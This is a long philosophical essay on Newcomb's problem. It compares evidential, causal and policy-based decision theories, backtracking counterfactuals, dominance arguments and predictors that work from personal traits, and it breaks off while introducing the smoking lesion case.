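# Newcomb's problem when the predictor simulates you: what the prediction responds to, and what "if I chose otherwise" means

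## Newcomb's problem and three ways to suppose an act

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what she believes and wants. The agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Before she chooses, a very reliable predictor forecasts her choice. It puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expects her to one-box and leaves the box empty if it expects her to two-box. The agent knows all of this.

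| | Predictor expected one-boxing (box full) | Predictor expected two-boxing (box empty) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick brought it into print in 1969. Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) printed Nozick's restatement of it for a wider audience. In Nozick's telling, a "Being" has already predicted many of your choices correctly, and many other people's choices in this very situation. Nozick put no number on its accuracy and left its method open. It might be a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of your brain, or God. Nozick also specified that the Being leaves the box empty if it predicts that you will let some random event decide, a condition that later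 versions often omit.

People have disagreed about what to do for half a century. Of the first 148 readers' letters that tried to resolve the problem, Nozick counted 89 for one box and 37 for both. The rest proposed some form of cheating or rejected the set-up as impossible. Philosophers lean towards two boxes. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, from a large poll of philosophers, show 39.0% accepting or leaning towards two boxes and 31.2% towards one, with about 31% giving some other answer. Those percentages cover 1,071 people; another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. Decision theorists are much less divided. Of the 48 who answered, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% one, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a separate breakdown of the same poll.

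People with no training in philosophy seem to answer Newcomb's problem differently depending on what they think the predictor is doing. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* describes two studies. Most participants one-boxed in the first, but most two-boxed in the second, which took more care to rule out the idea that the choice causes the earlier prediction. That extra care plausibly explains the different result, though this is a conjecture from comparing the two studies.

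### Two arguments and two formulas

The argument for taking both boxes starts from the fact that the predictor has finished its work, so the million is either in the opaque box or it isn't. If it is, two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and one-boxing yields $1,000,000. If it isn't, two-boxing yields $1,000 and one-boxing yields nothing. Two-boxing is $1,000 better in both cases, so decision theorists say that it *dominates* one-boxing.

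The argument for taking one box starts from what the agent should expect to find. If she takes both, the predictor almost certainly foresaw it, and she will go home with $1,000. If she takes one, it almost certainly foresaw that too, and she will go home with a million. Let R be the probability that the predictor is right, the same for either choice. Her expected winnings are then:

One-boxing: R × $1,000,000

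Two-boxing: R × $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,001,000 = $1,001,000 − R × $1,000,000

One-boxing comes out ahead when 2,000,000 × R is greater than 1,001,000, which means R greater than 0.5005. So the argument needs nothing like an oracle, only a predictor a shade better than a coin toss. With the 75% accurate predictor that Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, one-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000. At 99% the figures are $990,000 and $11,000. The predictor need not be equally good at spotting both kinds of chooser, either. All the calculation requires is that the box be more likely to be full given one-boxing than given two-boxing, by a margin of more than 0.001. (It does assume that every extra dollar is worth the same to the agent. Nozick pointed out that the cutoff moves if she values money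 differently.)

Evidential decision theory (EDT) makes this calculation into a general rule: choose the act that gives the highest expected value when you condition on having done it. As a formula,

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A & S)

Here A is an act, S runs over the possible states of the world, and u(A & S) is the value of the outcome when the agent does A in state S. P(S | A) is the ordinary conditional probability, P(S & A) divided by P(A). In Newcomb's problem the states are "full" and "empty", and P(S | A) depends on R.

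Causal decision theory (CDT) has a different rule: choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out several versions, which agree about Newcomb's problem. The simplest to write down is David Lewis's:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A & K)

Each K is what Lewis called a dependency hypothesis, a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. In Newcomb's problem two such hypotheses matter. On one, the box is full, so that taking it alone would bring $1,000,000 and taking both would bring $1,001,000. On the other, the box is empty. Let p be the agent's probability that it is full. Then:

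One-boxing: p × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Under CDT, two-boxing wins by exactly $1,000 whatever probability p the agent assigns to the box being full. CDT and EDT differ only in the probability they use for a hidden state s when evaluating an act a. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), EDT uses P(s | a) and CDT uses P(s).

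The result of Lewis's formula depends on how the possibilities are divided into hypotheses. Suppose we divide them into "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", with probabilities R and 1 − R whichever act is considered. Two-boxing then no longer dominates, and the calculation becomes the same as the one-boxer's, even though the formula still has the form of CDT. The causal theorist replies that the agent can affect whether the prediction is right, because the forecast is already fixed and switching acts would make a correct prediction incorrect. "Right" and "wrong" therefore describe something within her influence, so they are not dependency hypotheses, which are the only hypotheses Lewis allowed.

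Nozick used a case about heredity to explain why the agent should ignore a correlation she knows about. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died in his thirties of a genetic disease, and the gene responsible also inclines its carriers to scholarship. The man would somewhat prefer an academic career to one in baseball. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" for him to choose baseball because that choice would be evidence that he lacks the gene. The choice changes his estimate of who his father is but has no effect on the fact. Anyone who one-boxes needs to explain why Newcomb's problem is different. But Nozick acknowledged that whatever makes Newcomb's problem hard and the heredity case easy might also be a reason to decide them differently, so the parallel alone doesn't show that one should take both boxes.

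One-boxers point out that people who choose as they do almost always leave with a million dollars, while people who choose as CDT advises almost never do. Causal theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality, and that each of those millionaires passed up a further $1,000. A two-boxer can consistently wish to hear that she had one-boxed, since that would be excellent news about what was in the box, but she denies that the purpose of an act is to bring good news.

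### Conditioning and intervening

Both formulas answer the question "what if I took one box?", and they differ in what they allow to change along with the act. A small causal diagram makes this visible. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, draw Newcomb's problem with a variable for the agent's disposition to one-box or two-box, which influences both what the predictor forecasts and what the agent does:

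prediction ← disposition → act

Each arrow represents a direct causal influence. The prediction and the act together determine the payoff. No arrow connects the prediction and the act; they are correlated because they share a cause.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of all agents are disposed to one-box and half to two-box, that everyone acts as disposed, and that the predictor reads dispositions correctly 99% of the time.

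EDT supposes an act by *conditioning* on it, which means treating the act as something one has learned. If the agent learns that she one-boxes, she can infer that she has the one-boxing disposition, and so that the box is full with probability 0.99. If she learns that she two-boxes, the same inference gives 0.01. The inference runs backwards along one arrow, from act to disposition, and forwards along the other, from disposition to box, although the act does not influence the box.

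An *intervention* sets one variable directly, cuts it off from its usual causes, and leaves everything not downstream of it unchanged. The standard notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal models, is do(act = one-box). The intervention removes the arrow from disposition to act, so the act is no longer evidence of the disposition. Whichever act the agent supposes, her probability for a full box stays at its earlier value of one half. Formulations of CDT that use causal diagrams rely on this kind of supposition. Older formulations get the same result from the conditional "if I were to take one box, the million would be there". They hold the prediction fixed when they evaluate it, and exclude a *backtracking* reading, on which the past may differ to fit the supposed act.

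The two suppositions also require different evidence. As MacDermott and colleagues explain, an agent can find the numbers for EDT by watching similar people face the boxes and noting what they take and what they get. For CDT she would need a randomised trial, in which an experimenter assigns each person an act in a way the predictor could not have foreseen. In that trial the one-boxers would find a full box no more often than the two-boxers, and would average $1,000 less.

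### Supposing a different policy

Causal theorists readily grant that an agent who knows the game is coming should prepare for it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they can call it rational to cultivate a one-boxing disposition while maintaining that one-boxing itself is irrational. This concession shows that there is a third thing to vary. The agent can leave the act attached to its causes and suppose that she is a different sort of chooser, by intervening on the disposition instead. Both arrows are then downstream of the change, so the prediction moves together with the act. With the invented numbers from above:

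| What the agent does in supposing a choice | Chance of a full box: one-boxing, two-boxing | Expected winnings: one-boxing, two-boxing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Condition on the act | 0.99, 0.01 | $990,000, $11,000 |
| Intervene on the act | 0.5, 0.5 | $500,000, $501,000 |
| Intervene on the disposition | 0.99, 0.01 | $990,000, $11,000 |

Conditioning on the act and intervening on the disposition give the same figures here because everyone acts as they are disposed to, which makes the act perfect evidence of the disposition. If people sometimes acted against their disposition, the figures would differ.

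MacDermott and colleagues replace "disposition" with something more exact, the agent's decision rule, which determines how likely she is to perform each act given what she observes. They let the prediction depend on that rule. A theory that intervenes on the rule recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, and it can do so with an ordinary notion of causation. The matching experiment would randomly assign people rules, whereas the trial for CDT assigned them acts. Functional decision theory, proposed in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), intervenes on another variable, a logical fact about what the agent's decision function outputs.

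The more common word for such a rule is *policy*: a rule that fixes what the agent does, or with what probability, in each situation she might face. A policy is *ex ante optimal* if it has the best expected result as judged before the problem begins, counting its effect on predictions. Take the 75% accurate predictor again, and let the agent's policy be to one-box with probability q. Suppose that the chance of a full box climbs in a straight line from 0.25 at q = 0 to 0.75 at q = 1. The expected result of the policy is then

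(0.25 + 0.5q) × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = $251,000 + q × $499,000

which is highest at q = 1. The ex ante optimal policy is to one-box for certain. An agent who follows CDT at the moment of choice departs from it, even if she would have paid good money the day before to tie herself to it.

The phrase "counting its effect on predictions" can be read evidentially or causally. Cooper and colleagues use what they call an EDT notion of ex ante optimality, which evaluates how well the agent does conditional on her having a given policy. Someone who judges policies causally has to ask whether adopting the policy at the time of judgment could still affect the prediction. In Cooper and colleagues' example, the predictor works from the agent's DNA at birth. At any time after that, CDT still favours a policy of two-boxing, because no resolution she makes can change what the predictor read. If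 the predictor instead examined her character last Tuesday, a resolution she made on Monday could have affected the prediction.

The payoff table and the accuracy are the same for both predictors, but they don't determine whether the forecast would have been different if the agent had adopted a different policy. That depends on how the predictor works, which is what differs between the cases below. For each case, we can ask what the predictor responds to and what the agent varies when she supposes that she chooses differently.

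## The original problem: a predictor whose method is not stated

Nozick's predictor has an excellent record and works by some method he never describes. Readers who accept all of that can still disagree about the sentence "if I took one box, I would get a million". Suppose the predictor never errs, and a woman has just taken both boxes and gone home with $1,000. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, thinks that many of us can hear each of these as true:

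- If she had one-boxed, the predictor would have foreseen it, so she would have got $1,000,000.
- If she had one-boxed, the predictor would still have forecast two-boxing, so she would have got nothing.

In a backtracking counterfactual, if the agent had chosen otherwise, the forecast would have been different too. An agent who decides by such counterfactuals will take one box, while an agent who holds the forecast fixed will take both.

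### What an excellent record tells the agent

A predictor can have high overall accuracy even if its predictions don't vary with people's choices. Suppose that 990 out of 1,000 people took both boxes and the predictor forecast two-boxing every time. It was right 99% of the time, but all ten one-boxers found an empty box, and no decision theory would favor one-boxing for the next person. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, reports that Isaac Levi in 1975 took the problem to specify only high overall accuracy and concluded that it had no determinate answer. To fix this, Neal requires the predictor to be right equally often about people who take one box and people who take two. The calculations with R in the previous section already assumed this.

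David Wolpert and Gregory Benford claimed in 2011 that Newcomb's problem conflates two games. In one, the prediction depends probabilistically on the choice, so one-boxers usually find the million, while in the other the prediction and the choice are probabilistically independent. If they are right, one-boxers and two-boxers are each correct about a different game.

Neal replies that the second game discards the predictor's skill, which is the defining feature of the problem. This seems right. If the forecast and the choice were independent, the chance of a full box would be the same whatever the agent took. EDT would then also recommend two-boxing, for the extra $1,000, and there would be no dispute. A two-boxer facing the original problem doesn't believe that the forecast and her choice are independent, since she expects to find the box empty. She uses the same probability of a full box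 for both acts only because she thinks her choice has no effect on the box's contents.

### Gibbard and Harper's formula

In 1978 the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, following a suggestion of Robert Stalnaker's, built a decision theory on sentences of the form "if I did A, S would follow". Philosophers write this as A □→ S. Their rule is to choose the act with the highest value of

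U(A) = Σ P(A □→ S) × u(A & S)

Where EDT has the conditional probability P(S | A), they have the probability that a conditional sentence is true.

*Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* (Dorst 2013) explains how they get from this formula to two-boxing. They call a state S causally independent of the choice between A and B when A □→ S and B □→ S have the same truth value. They take "the box is full" to be causally independent of the choice because the money is already in the box or it isn't. The two counterfactuals about a full box then have the same probability, so two-boxing comes out $1,000 better, as it does under Lewis's formula.

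The same formula recommends one box if the agent reads the conditionals as backtracking. With a 99% accurate predictor, such an agent gives "if I one-boxed, the box would be full" a probability of 0.99 and "if I two-boxed, the box would be full" a probability of 0.01, which are the probabilities EDT uses. Gibbard and Harper therefore have to exclude backtracking, and they do so even for a predictor they call infallible, meaning one that always in fact predicts correctly. On their reading, if an agent is going to two-box, then "if I were to one-box, the predictor would have predicted it" is false.

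They exclude it because they want the formula to measure what an act would bring about. David Lewis's *Causal Decision Theory* (1981) gives an example of what goes wrong otherwise. Lewis imagines that stroking his cat, Bruce, has no influence on whether Bruce purrs, but that he would stroke Bruce only if he were in a mood that makes Bruce purr by "emotional telepathy". "If I stroked Bruce, he would purr" is then true on a backtracking reading, because we reason back from the stroking to the mood and forward from the mood to the purring. But stroking Bruce to get a purr would be useless. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's disposition corresponds to the mood and the forecast corresponds to the purring.

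### Lewis's default, and his decision theory

Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, argued that the ban on backtracking matches what people mean by default, so it is not just a stipulation. In his example, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. A backtracking argument gives the opposite answer. Jim is too proud to ask for help after such a quarrel, so if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help him.

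Lewis accepts the second line of reasoning in the context it creates, but notes that the effect doesn't last. If we are then asked whether Jim loses anything by being proud, we say no, because it would be useless for him to ask. We have gone back to assuming that the quarrel happened. Lewis explains this shift by saying that counterfactuals are vague and that context settles how to make them precise. The *standard resolution* keeps the past as it was. Backtracking needs a special context, and English tends to mark it with the clumsier "would have to have been".

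Lewis defends the default by appealing to how people reason and to what the default explains. When we suppose that something about the present were different, we freely use what we know about the past, but we don't feel free to use everything we know about the future. Lewis thinks this asymmetry is what we have in mind when we call the past fixed and the future open. He also analyses causation as chains of counterfactual dependence, so the asymmetry explains why causes don't ordinarily come after their effects.

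In ordinary cases the standard resolution amounts to a recipe. Take the actual past until shortly before the supposed act, make the smallest change that lets the act happen, and let events unfold from there by the laws of nature. The predictor made its forecast well before that point, so the forecast stays. (Lewis did not accept the recipe as a general analysis, partly because it rules out time travel by fiat. It also runs into trouble if the laws are deterministic, as McNamara discusses in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*.)

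But Lewis rules out backtracking only by default. He says that some contexts call for it, so it takes a further argument to show that choosing between the boxes isn't one of them.

He supplies that argument in his decision theory. The dependency hypotheses in his formula can be spelled out as patterns of counterfactuals, one for each act. With two acts and two possible states of the box, there are four patterns:

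| Pattern | If I took one box, it would be | If I took both, it would be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full regardless | full | full |
| Empty regardless | empty | empty |
| Box rewards one-boxing | full | empty |
| Box rewards two-boxing | empty | full |

An agent who backtracks puts nearly all her credence in the third row. Lewis doesn't allow this, because the hypotheses are about what depends causally on the act, and backtracking counterfactuals don't express causal dependence. An agent who is sure that she can't affect the box must divide her credence between the first two rows, the two hypotheses that led to two-boxing in the previous section.

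Lewis's reason for caring only about causal dependence generalizes the point of Nozick's heredity case. Suppose you can take or leave a small good worth g, and you may also suffer a great evil that would leave you worse off by e. You can't influence the evil, but taking the good is a sign that it is coming. Under EDT, you should decline the good whenever taking it raises the probability of the evil by more than g/e. In Newcomb's problem the small good is $1,000 and the evil is missing out on $1,000,000, so g/e is 0.001, the same margin as in the one-boxer's calculation. Lewis says that declining the good is playing the ostrich, because it only shields you from the bad news.

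A one-boxer can fairly object that this assumes only what she influences should count. But it shows what Lewis is trying to hold fixed. He even thought the forecast could come after the choice without changing the character of the problem, as long as the choice didn't affect the forecast. So it matters to him that the forecast is in the past only because we can't ordinarily influence the past.

### Objections to the ban on backtracking

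In 1978, Hunter and Richter objected to Gibbard and Harper's claims about the truth values and probabilities of these counterfactuals. They argued that if those claims are wrong, Gibbard and Harper's method does not adequately represent rational choice.

Dorst develops an objection of this kind. Suppose the predictor is right in all the nearby possibilities, meaning the ways things could easily have gone. Then in the nearest possibilities where the agent one-boxes, the predictor foresaw it. "If I one-boxed, the box would be full" is therefore true, and "if I two-boxed, the box would be full" is false. So the state of the box fails Gibbard and Harper's own test of causal independence, and with a completely reliable predictor, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000 by their formula. Dorst thinks the agent has to regard the predictor as reliable in this sense, because she could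 hardly be so confident that it was right about her if she believed that it erred in many nearby possibilities.

The causal theorist can answer that Dorst measures nearness differently from Lewis. On Lewis's standard resolution, the closest possibility in which a two-boxer takes one box shares her actual past, including the prediction, so the predictor is wrong there. Similarly, a good barometer agrees with the weather on nearly every day that could easily have come about, but it doesn't follow that if someone pushed the needle to "storm", there would be a storm. The two sides disagree about whether supposing a different choice is like pushing the needle or like finding it in a different position.

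In *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*, Horgan (1981) accepted Lewis's account of the vagueness but drew the opposite conclusion. If counterfactuals can be resolved either way, we need to ask which way suits this decision, and Horgan argued for backtracking. The critical blog post *against newcomb* (thiagovscoelho, 2025) describes his supporting idea, which Horgan called *act-independent knowledge*. The agent knows that the forecast will almost certainly match her act, and this knowledge doesn't depend on evidence about which act she will choose. So when she deliberates, she can disregard the outcomes in which the predictor is wrong.

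Horgan put the contrast in terms of what is within the agent's power, assuming a predictor that is certain to be right. The two-boxer reasons that the opaque box is either full or empty. If it is full, she has the power to get $1,001,000 or $1,000,000, and if it is empty, $1,000 or nothing. Either way, she does better by taking both boxes. The one-boxer reasons that she lacks the power to make the prediction false, so she cannot get $1,001,000 or $0. She can only take both boxes and get $1,000, or take one and get $1,000,000.

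Horgan's argument seems to assume, at one step, what it sets out to show. The agent's confidence that the prediction will match her act is independent of her *evidence* about which act she will choose, but that doesn't make the match independent of the act. If the predictor has forecast two-boxing and she takes one box, she makes the forecast wrong. To hold the match fixed and let the contents of the box vary, Horgan has to assume that a supposition should preserve what the agent is nearly certain of, even if that means varying things her choice can't affect. Only someone already sympathetic to one-boxing is likely to grant that.

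But the two-boxer has much the same difficulty. Lewis's default describes ordinary talk and allows for exceptions. To show that this case isn't an exception, the causal theorist points out that the agent has no influence over the box, but whether influence is what matters was the original question. So I don't think the semantics of counterfactuals can settle the dispute for either side. Horgan's later work fits this diagnosis. According to thiagovscoelho, Horgan's third essay on the problem drops counterfactuals and relies on act-independent knowledge alone. Horgan could not show that one-boxing is the only rational choice, and he described the problem as a "deep antinomy of practical reason" in which two genuine principles of rationality, expected utility and dominance, conflict.

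thiagovscoelho also denies that act-independent knowledge is possible, on the ground that one can know that act and forecast will match only by knowing what each of them is. That is too strong. A shopper can know that a reliable till will print the right total before she knows what the total is. His fallback is a dilemma about any mechanism that links the forecast to the act. If the mechanism bypasses the agent's deliberation, she has no real decision to make, and if it leaves her deliberation open, she can't be sure of the match. Whether she can escape the dilemma depends on how the predictor works, since a predictor might foresee the deliberation itself.

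Noonan, in *Two-boxing is irrational*, doubts that the ban on backtracking fits English. Someone known to be obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep can truly say, "If I had got up at six instead of eight, I would have gone to bed at ten instead of midnight." An agent who hasn't yet decided would naturally say that if she took one box she would get a million, and it would be bizarre for her to say she would get nothing. Noonan's argument doesn't depend on these examples, because he allows Gibbard and Harper to stipulate what their conditional means.

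Noonan's main argument is about aims. By the time a two-boxer has decided, she expects to leave with $1,000 and believes that one-boxers leave with a million. The only aim that two-boxing serves better is "to get more than I would if I took one box". Noonan holds that such an aim justifies an act only if the agent can combine it with her beliefs to get an aim stated without "would". For example, suppose a businessman wants to make more than his rival would have made in his place. If he thinks his rival would have made $1 million, his aim becomes "make more than $1 million", which gives him a reason to turn down an easy deal worth $900,000. The two-boxer thinks she would get nothing by taking one box, so her aim becomes "get more than nothing". But she can't deny that she will get more than nothing if she takes one box, since all the evidence indicates that she will get a million. So that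 aim gives her no reason to prefer both boxes.

I doubt this would persuade a causal theorist. Noonan tests whether one-boxing would achieve the aim by asking what the agent will get *if* she one-boxes, which relies on the conditional probability that EDT uses. Once the agent is confident that the box is empty, she will say that taking it alone would get her nothing, and that this is a good reason to take the $1,000 as well. Lewis had already conceded, in a passage Noonan quotes, that "one-boxers are convinced by indicative conditionals" and two-boxers by counterfactual ones.

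All of this assumes that backtracking, if correct, would favour one box. John Martin Fischer denied this, claiming that a two-boxer could accept the backtracking counterfactuals and still keep the dominance argument. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, argues that Fischer does not succeed in showing this.

### Whether causal decision theory needs counterfactuals

Some philosophers who favour CDT prefer to state it without counterfactuals. Schwarz, in *An argument against some causal decision theories*, shows that Gibbard and Harper's formula can go wrong even in a case with no predictor. In the example, it is raining heavily, and the probability that you will stay in is 4/5. A dry walk is worth 5 to you, a wet walk −5, and staying in at most 1. Suppose we replace the state "it isn't raining" with "either it isn't raining, or you go for a walk if and only if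 you don't *actually* go for a walk". The second half is false whatever you do, so the two descriptions are equivalent.

They come apart after the words "if I went for a walk". There "actually" still refers to the real world, where you probably stay in. In the supposed situation you do walk, so the second half of the description is true. "If I went for a walk, the no-rain state would obtain" therefore gets a probability of at least 4/5, and the formula values the walk at no less than

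4/5 × 5 − 1/5 × 5 = 3

Staying in is worth at most 1, so by the formula you should go out into the rain. This is a problem with the theory's wording, not with the idea that you should hold the weather fixed. Lewis required the states in his counterfactuals to be about occurrences entirely distinct from the act, and a similar rule would block Schwarz's example. But the rule would have to restrict how states are described, because both descriptions pick out the same state.

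Gallow gives another case that the simple formula can't handle. You are offered a bet on a coin toss that costs $100 and pays $1 if you win, so you would lose either $99 or $100 by taking it. If there is no fact about how the coin would have landed, then "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" might both be false. Each would then get probability zero, and the formula would value the bet at zero even though taking it guarantees a loss. Lewis's version avoids this by using counterfactuals about *chances*, such as "if I took the bet, there would be a 50% chance of losing $100".

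Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that counterfactual decision theory differs from causal decision theory and is better. In one of his cases, you want a window broken, and someone else has already thrown a rock that will break it. Throwing your own rock would take some effort, and it would knock the other one aside and break the window instead. You should save your energy, because the window will break whether or not you throw. But your throw would *cause* the window to break, so a theory that credits acts with their effects seems to count this in favour of throwing.

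Gallow agrees about the window but denies that CDT implies otherwise. One event can cause another, as your throw would cause the breaking. *Whether* you do something can also influence *whether* something else happens, but your throw has no such influence here, since the window breaks either way. Gallow argues from the texts that the founders of CDT meant influence, even if they sometimes wrote loosely about effects, and that all of them accepted a counterfactual version of the theory. The dispute with Hedden is therefore largely about names, but it does affect how to read the usual slogan that CDT evaluates an act by its "causal consequences". These are the things that depend on which act the agent chooses.

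But counterfactuals alone don't justify two-boxing, because they also have backtracking readings. Gallow's causal theorist has to specify the readings that hold fixed whatever the choice doesn't influence. Kment's theory in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* already includes this restriction, since it evaluates an act at possible worlds that match the actual one in every fact the decision doesn't causally affect.

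### Whether dominance is a good reason to take both boxes

Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, recommend two-boxing but think the dominance argument for it is unsound. Plain dominance is not enough to justify a choice. Suppose an extortionist credibly threatens to smash your windscreen unless you pay $10. You are $10 better off not paying whether the windscreen is broken or intact, but you should pay, because paying affects whether it gets broken. Two-boxers therefore appeal to *causal* dominance, which compares acts only across states that the agent knows she can't influence.

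Spencer and Wells think this principle fails too. In their example, the agent can press a white button or a black one, with either hand, and she gets whatever is in the box of that colour. One box holds $100 and the other is empty. A hostile predictor has tried to put the $100 in the box she won't choose. It predicts the colour correctly for 90% of right-handed presses but does no better than chance for left-handed ones. Pressing with the right hand also earns a $5 bonus.

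Whichever button the agent presses, and wherever the $100 is, she gets $5 more by using her right hand than her left, so pressing left-handed is causally dominated. But people who use their right hand get an average of 0.1 × $100 + $5 = $15, and people who use their left hand get an average of $50. Spencer and Wells judge that the agent is rationally required to use her left hand.

One-boxers will ask why the same reasoning doesn't support taking one box. Spencer and Wells point to a difference in luck. Everyone in the button case chooses in a room containing $105. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers almost always choose in a room containing more than a million dollars, and two-boxers in a room containing $1,000. The one-boxers' wealth is therefore not evidence that they chose well.

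They also offer a new argument for two-boxing. The *actual value* of an act is the value of the outcome that would in fact result from it. An agent should maximise actual value whenever it can guide her. This requires an option that she can know to be best, and could still know to be best on the assumption that she will choose it. Two-boxing meets this condition. The agent doesn't know how much she would get, but she knows that it is $1,000 more than she would get by one-boxing, and she would still know this if she became sure that she will two-box. No button press meets the condition. For example, if she expects to press white with her right hand, she has reason to think that the money is in the black box.

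But Spencer and Wells define "would" as the non-backtracking conditional, which holds the forecast fixed. A one-boxer who reads it as backtracking will say that the actual value of taking one box is almost certainly a million dollars. She will also deny that being in the richer room is a matter of luck, since on her reading a two-boxer would have been there if he had taken one box. Their argument gives two-boxers a better foundation than causal dominance if the button case is right, but it gives a one-boxer no new reason to hold the forecast fixed.

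## A predictor that works from traits

Suppose the predictor knows only ordinary facts about the chooser, such as her age, her schooling, a gene or her answers to a questionnaire, along with how people like her have chosen before. It uses this information to decide whether to fill the box, without modeling her reasoning. Neal describes how a rich, unscrupulous person could build such a predictor today.

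### How accurate such a predictor could be

The predictor starts by sorting people into categories. One of Neal's examples uses 16 categories, based on whether a person was born in North America, has taken a philosophy course, is under 180 cm tall, and has a brain larger than 1,300 cm³. A fact can help predict a choice without causing it. Height probably has little influence on the choice, but shorter people are more often women, and women might choose differently on average.

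For each category, the predictor needs to know what share of the population belongs to it and what share of its members would one-box. The one-boxing rates are hard to get because people often act differently in real situations than they say they would in hypothetical ones. So the predictor tells a large sample of people that they face a real Newcomb problem with accuracy R, fakes a track record (perhaps by bribing people to pose as past participants), and watches what they do. If the results show that it can't achieve R, it tries a lower figure on a fresh sample, and repeats this until it can achieve the accuracy it advertises, so that participants from then on have a true belief about its accuracy.

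Neal gives an example with two groups. Call them the majority group, with 80% of the population, and the minority group, with 20%. In the majority group 5% would one-box, and in the minority group 55% would. One-boxers therefore make up 4% + 11% = 15% of the population. The obvious rule is to forecast two-boxing for everyone in the majority group and one-boxing for everyone in the minority group. That rule is right about 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. To reach the equal accuracy that Neal requires, his predictor randomises a little. It always forecasts one-boxing for the minority group, and it forecasts one-boxing for members of the majority group with probability 0.139. Its accuracy is then:

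One-boxers: (0.11 + 0.139 × 0.04) / 0.15 = 0.770

Two-boxers: (0.861 × 0.76) / 0.85 = 0.770

No other choice of probabilities does better with these two groups. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth $770,000 at this accuracy and two-boxing $231,000, if the participant can apply the overall accuracy to herself.

The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky came fairly close to running this in 1992. As Neal recounts, they told 40 people that a program from MIT had forecast their choice from their answers to earlier questions, and that 92% of those who took one box had found the large prize of 250 points, against 17% of those who took both. Of the 40 people, 65% took one box. The program did not exist, and the stakes were about a dollar. But Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule, using the earlier answers, that would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers.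 They fitted the rule to the same 40 people, so its true accuracy is probably lower, but EDT recommends taking one box at any accuracy above 50.05%.

### What the participant knows about herself

Even a predictor that is equally accurate about both kinds of chooser can fail to create a Newcomb problem. Suppose the participant knows she is in the majority group and how the predictor treats that group. The chance of a full box is then 0.139 whatever she does. EDT values one-boxing at $139,000 and two-boxing at $140,000, so it agrees with CDT. If she knows she is in the minority group, she knows the box is full, and both theories again recommend two-boxing.

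If she doesn't know her group, perhaps because it depends on a gene variant, her choice is evidence about it. Her probability of being in the minority group starts at 0.2. It rises to 0.11/0.15 = 0.733 if she one-boxes and falls to 0.09/0.85 = 0.106 if she two-boxes. The chance of a full box is then 0.770 if she one-boxes and 0.230 if she two-boxes.

Neal turns this into a condition on any genuine Newcomb problem. Let C be "the prediction is correct", and let B be everything the participant knows, including where she lives, whether she has a headache and how her deliberation is going. Then:

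P(C | one-box & B) = P(C | two-box & B) = R

In words, nothing she knows changes how accurate she should take the predictor to be about her, given her choice.

*The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger, 2019) tells a story that breaks this condition. (The paper's own case for one-boxing is that a rational person's intentions must cohere over time.) Cassandra, an oracle who is right 99% of the time, asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. Neal points out that she could have worked out beforehand that it would be empty. Her classmates had just scoffed at someone for taking one box, so she knew what philosophy students do and what Cassandra would expect of her.

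Real people know a lot about themselves, so the condition might seem impossible to meet. Neal tests it by calculating what a participant should believe if she knows her group but has little idea how people in each group choose. He sets R at 0.7. If the two groups are the same size and she is equally ignorant about both, her probability that the forecast is right stays at exactly 0.7. If the groups are split 80/20, it becomes about 0.72 in the larger group and 0.63 in the smaller one. In his most extreme example, she has lopsided expectations about the two groups. If she belongs to the smaller group, her probability that the forecast is right is then 0.769 if she one-boxes and only 0.287 if she two-boxes.

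That participant is nowhere near satisfying Neal's condition, but EDT and CDT still recommend different choices. If she two-boxes, the forecast has a 0.287 chance of being right, so the box has a 0.713 chance of being full. That chance is 0.056 higher if she one-boxes, and EDT recommends one-boxing whenever the difference is more than 0.001. Under EDT, one-boxing has an expected value of $769,000 and two-boxing $714,000. Neal's condition is therefore stricter than it has to be for the theories to conflict. They agree only when the participant already knows so much that her choice gives her almost no further evidence about whether the box is full.

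### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

The best-known trait case has no predictor. In Arif Ahmed's version of the smoking lesion problem, Susan is deciding whether to smoke. Smoking is correlated with lung cancer, but only because a lesion tends to cause both. Among people with the lesion, smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers, and the same is true among people without it. Susan would enjoy smoking, but she would much rather avoid cancer. Ahmed, who defends EDT, thinks it is clear that she should smoke, and Neal knows of nobody who disagrees. CDT recommends smoking because smoking can't give her the lesion, and functional decision theory recommends it too. EDT seems to recommend abstaining, because smoking would be evidence that she will get cancer.

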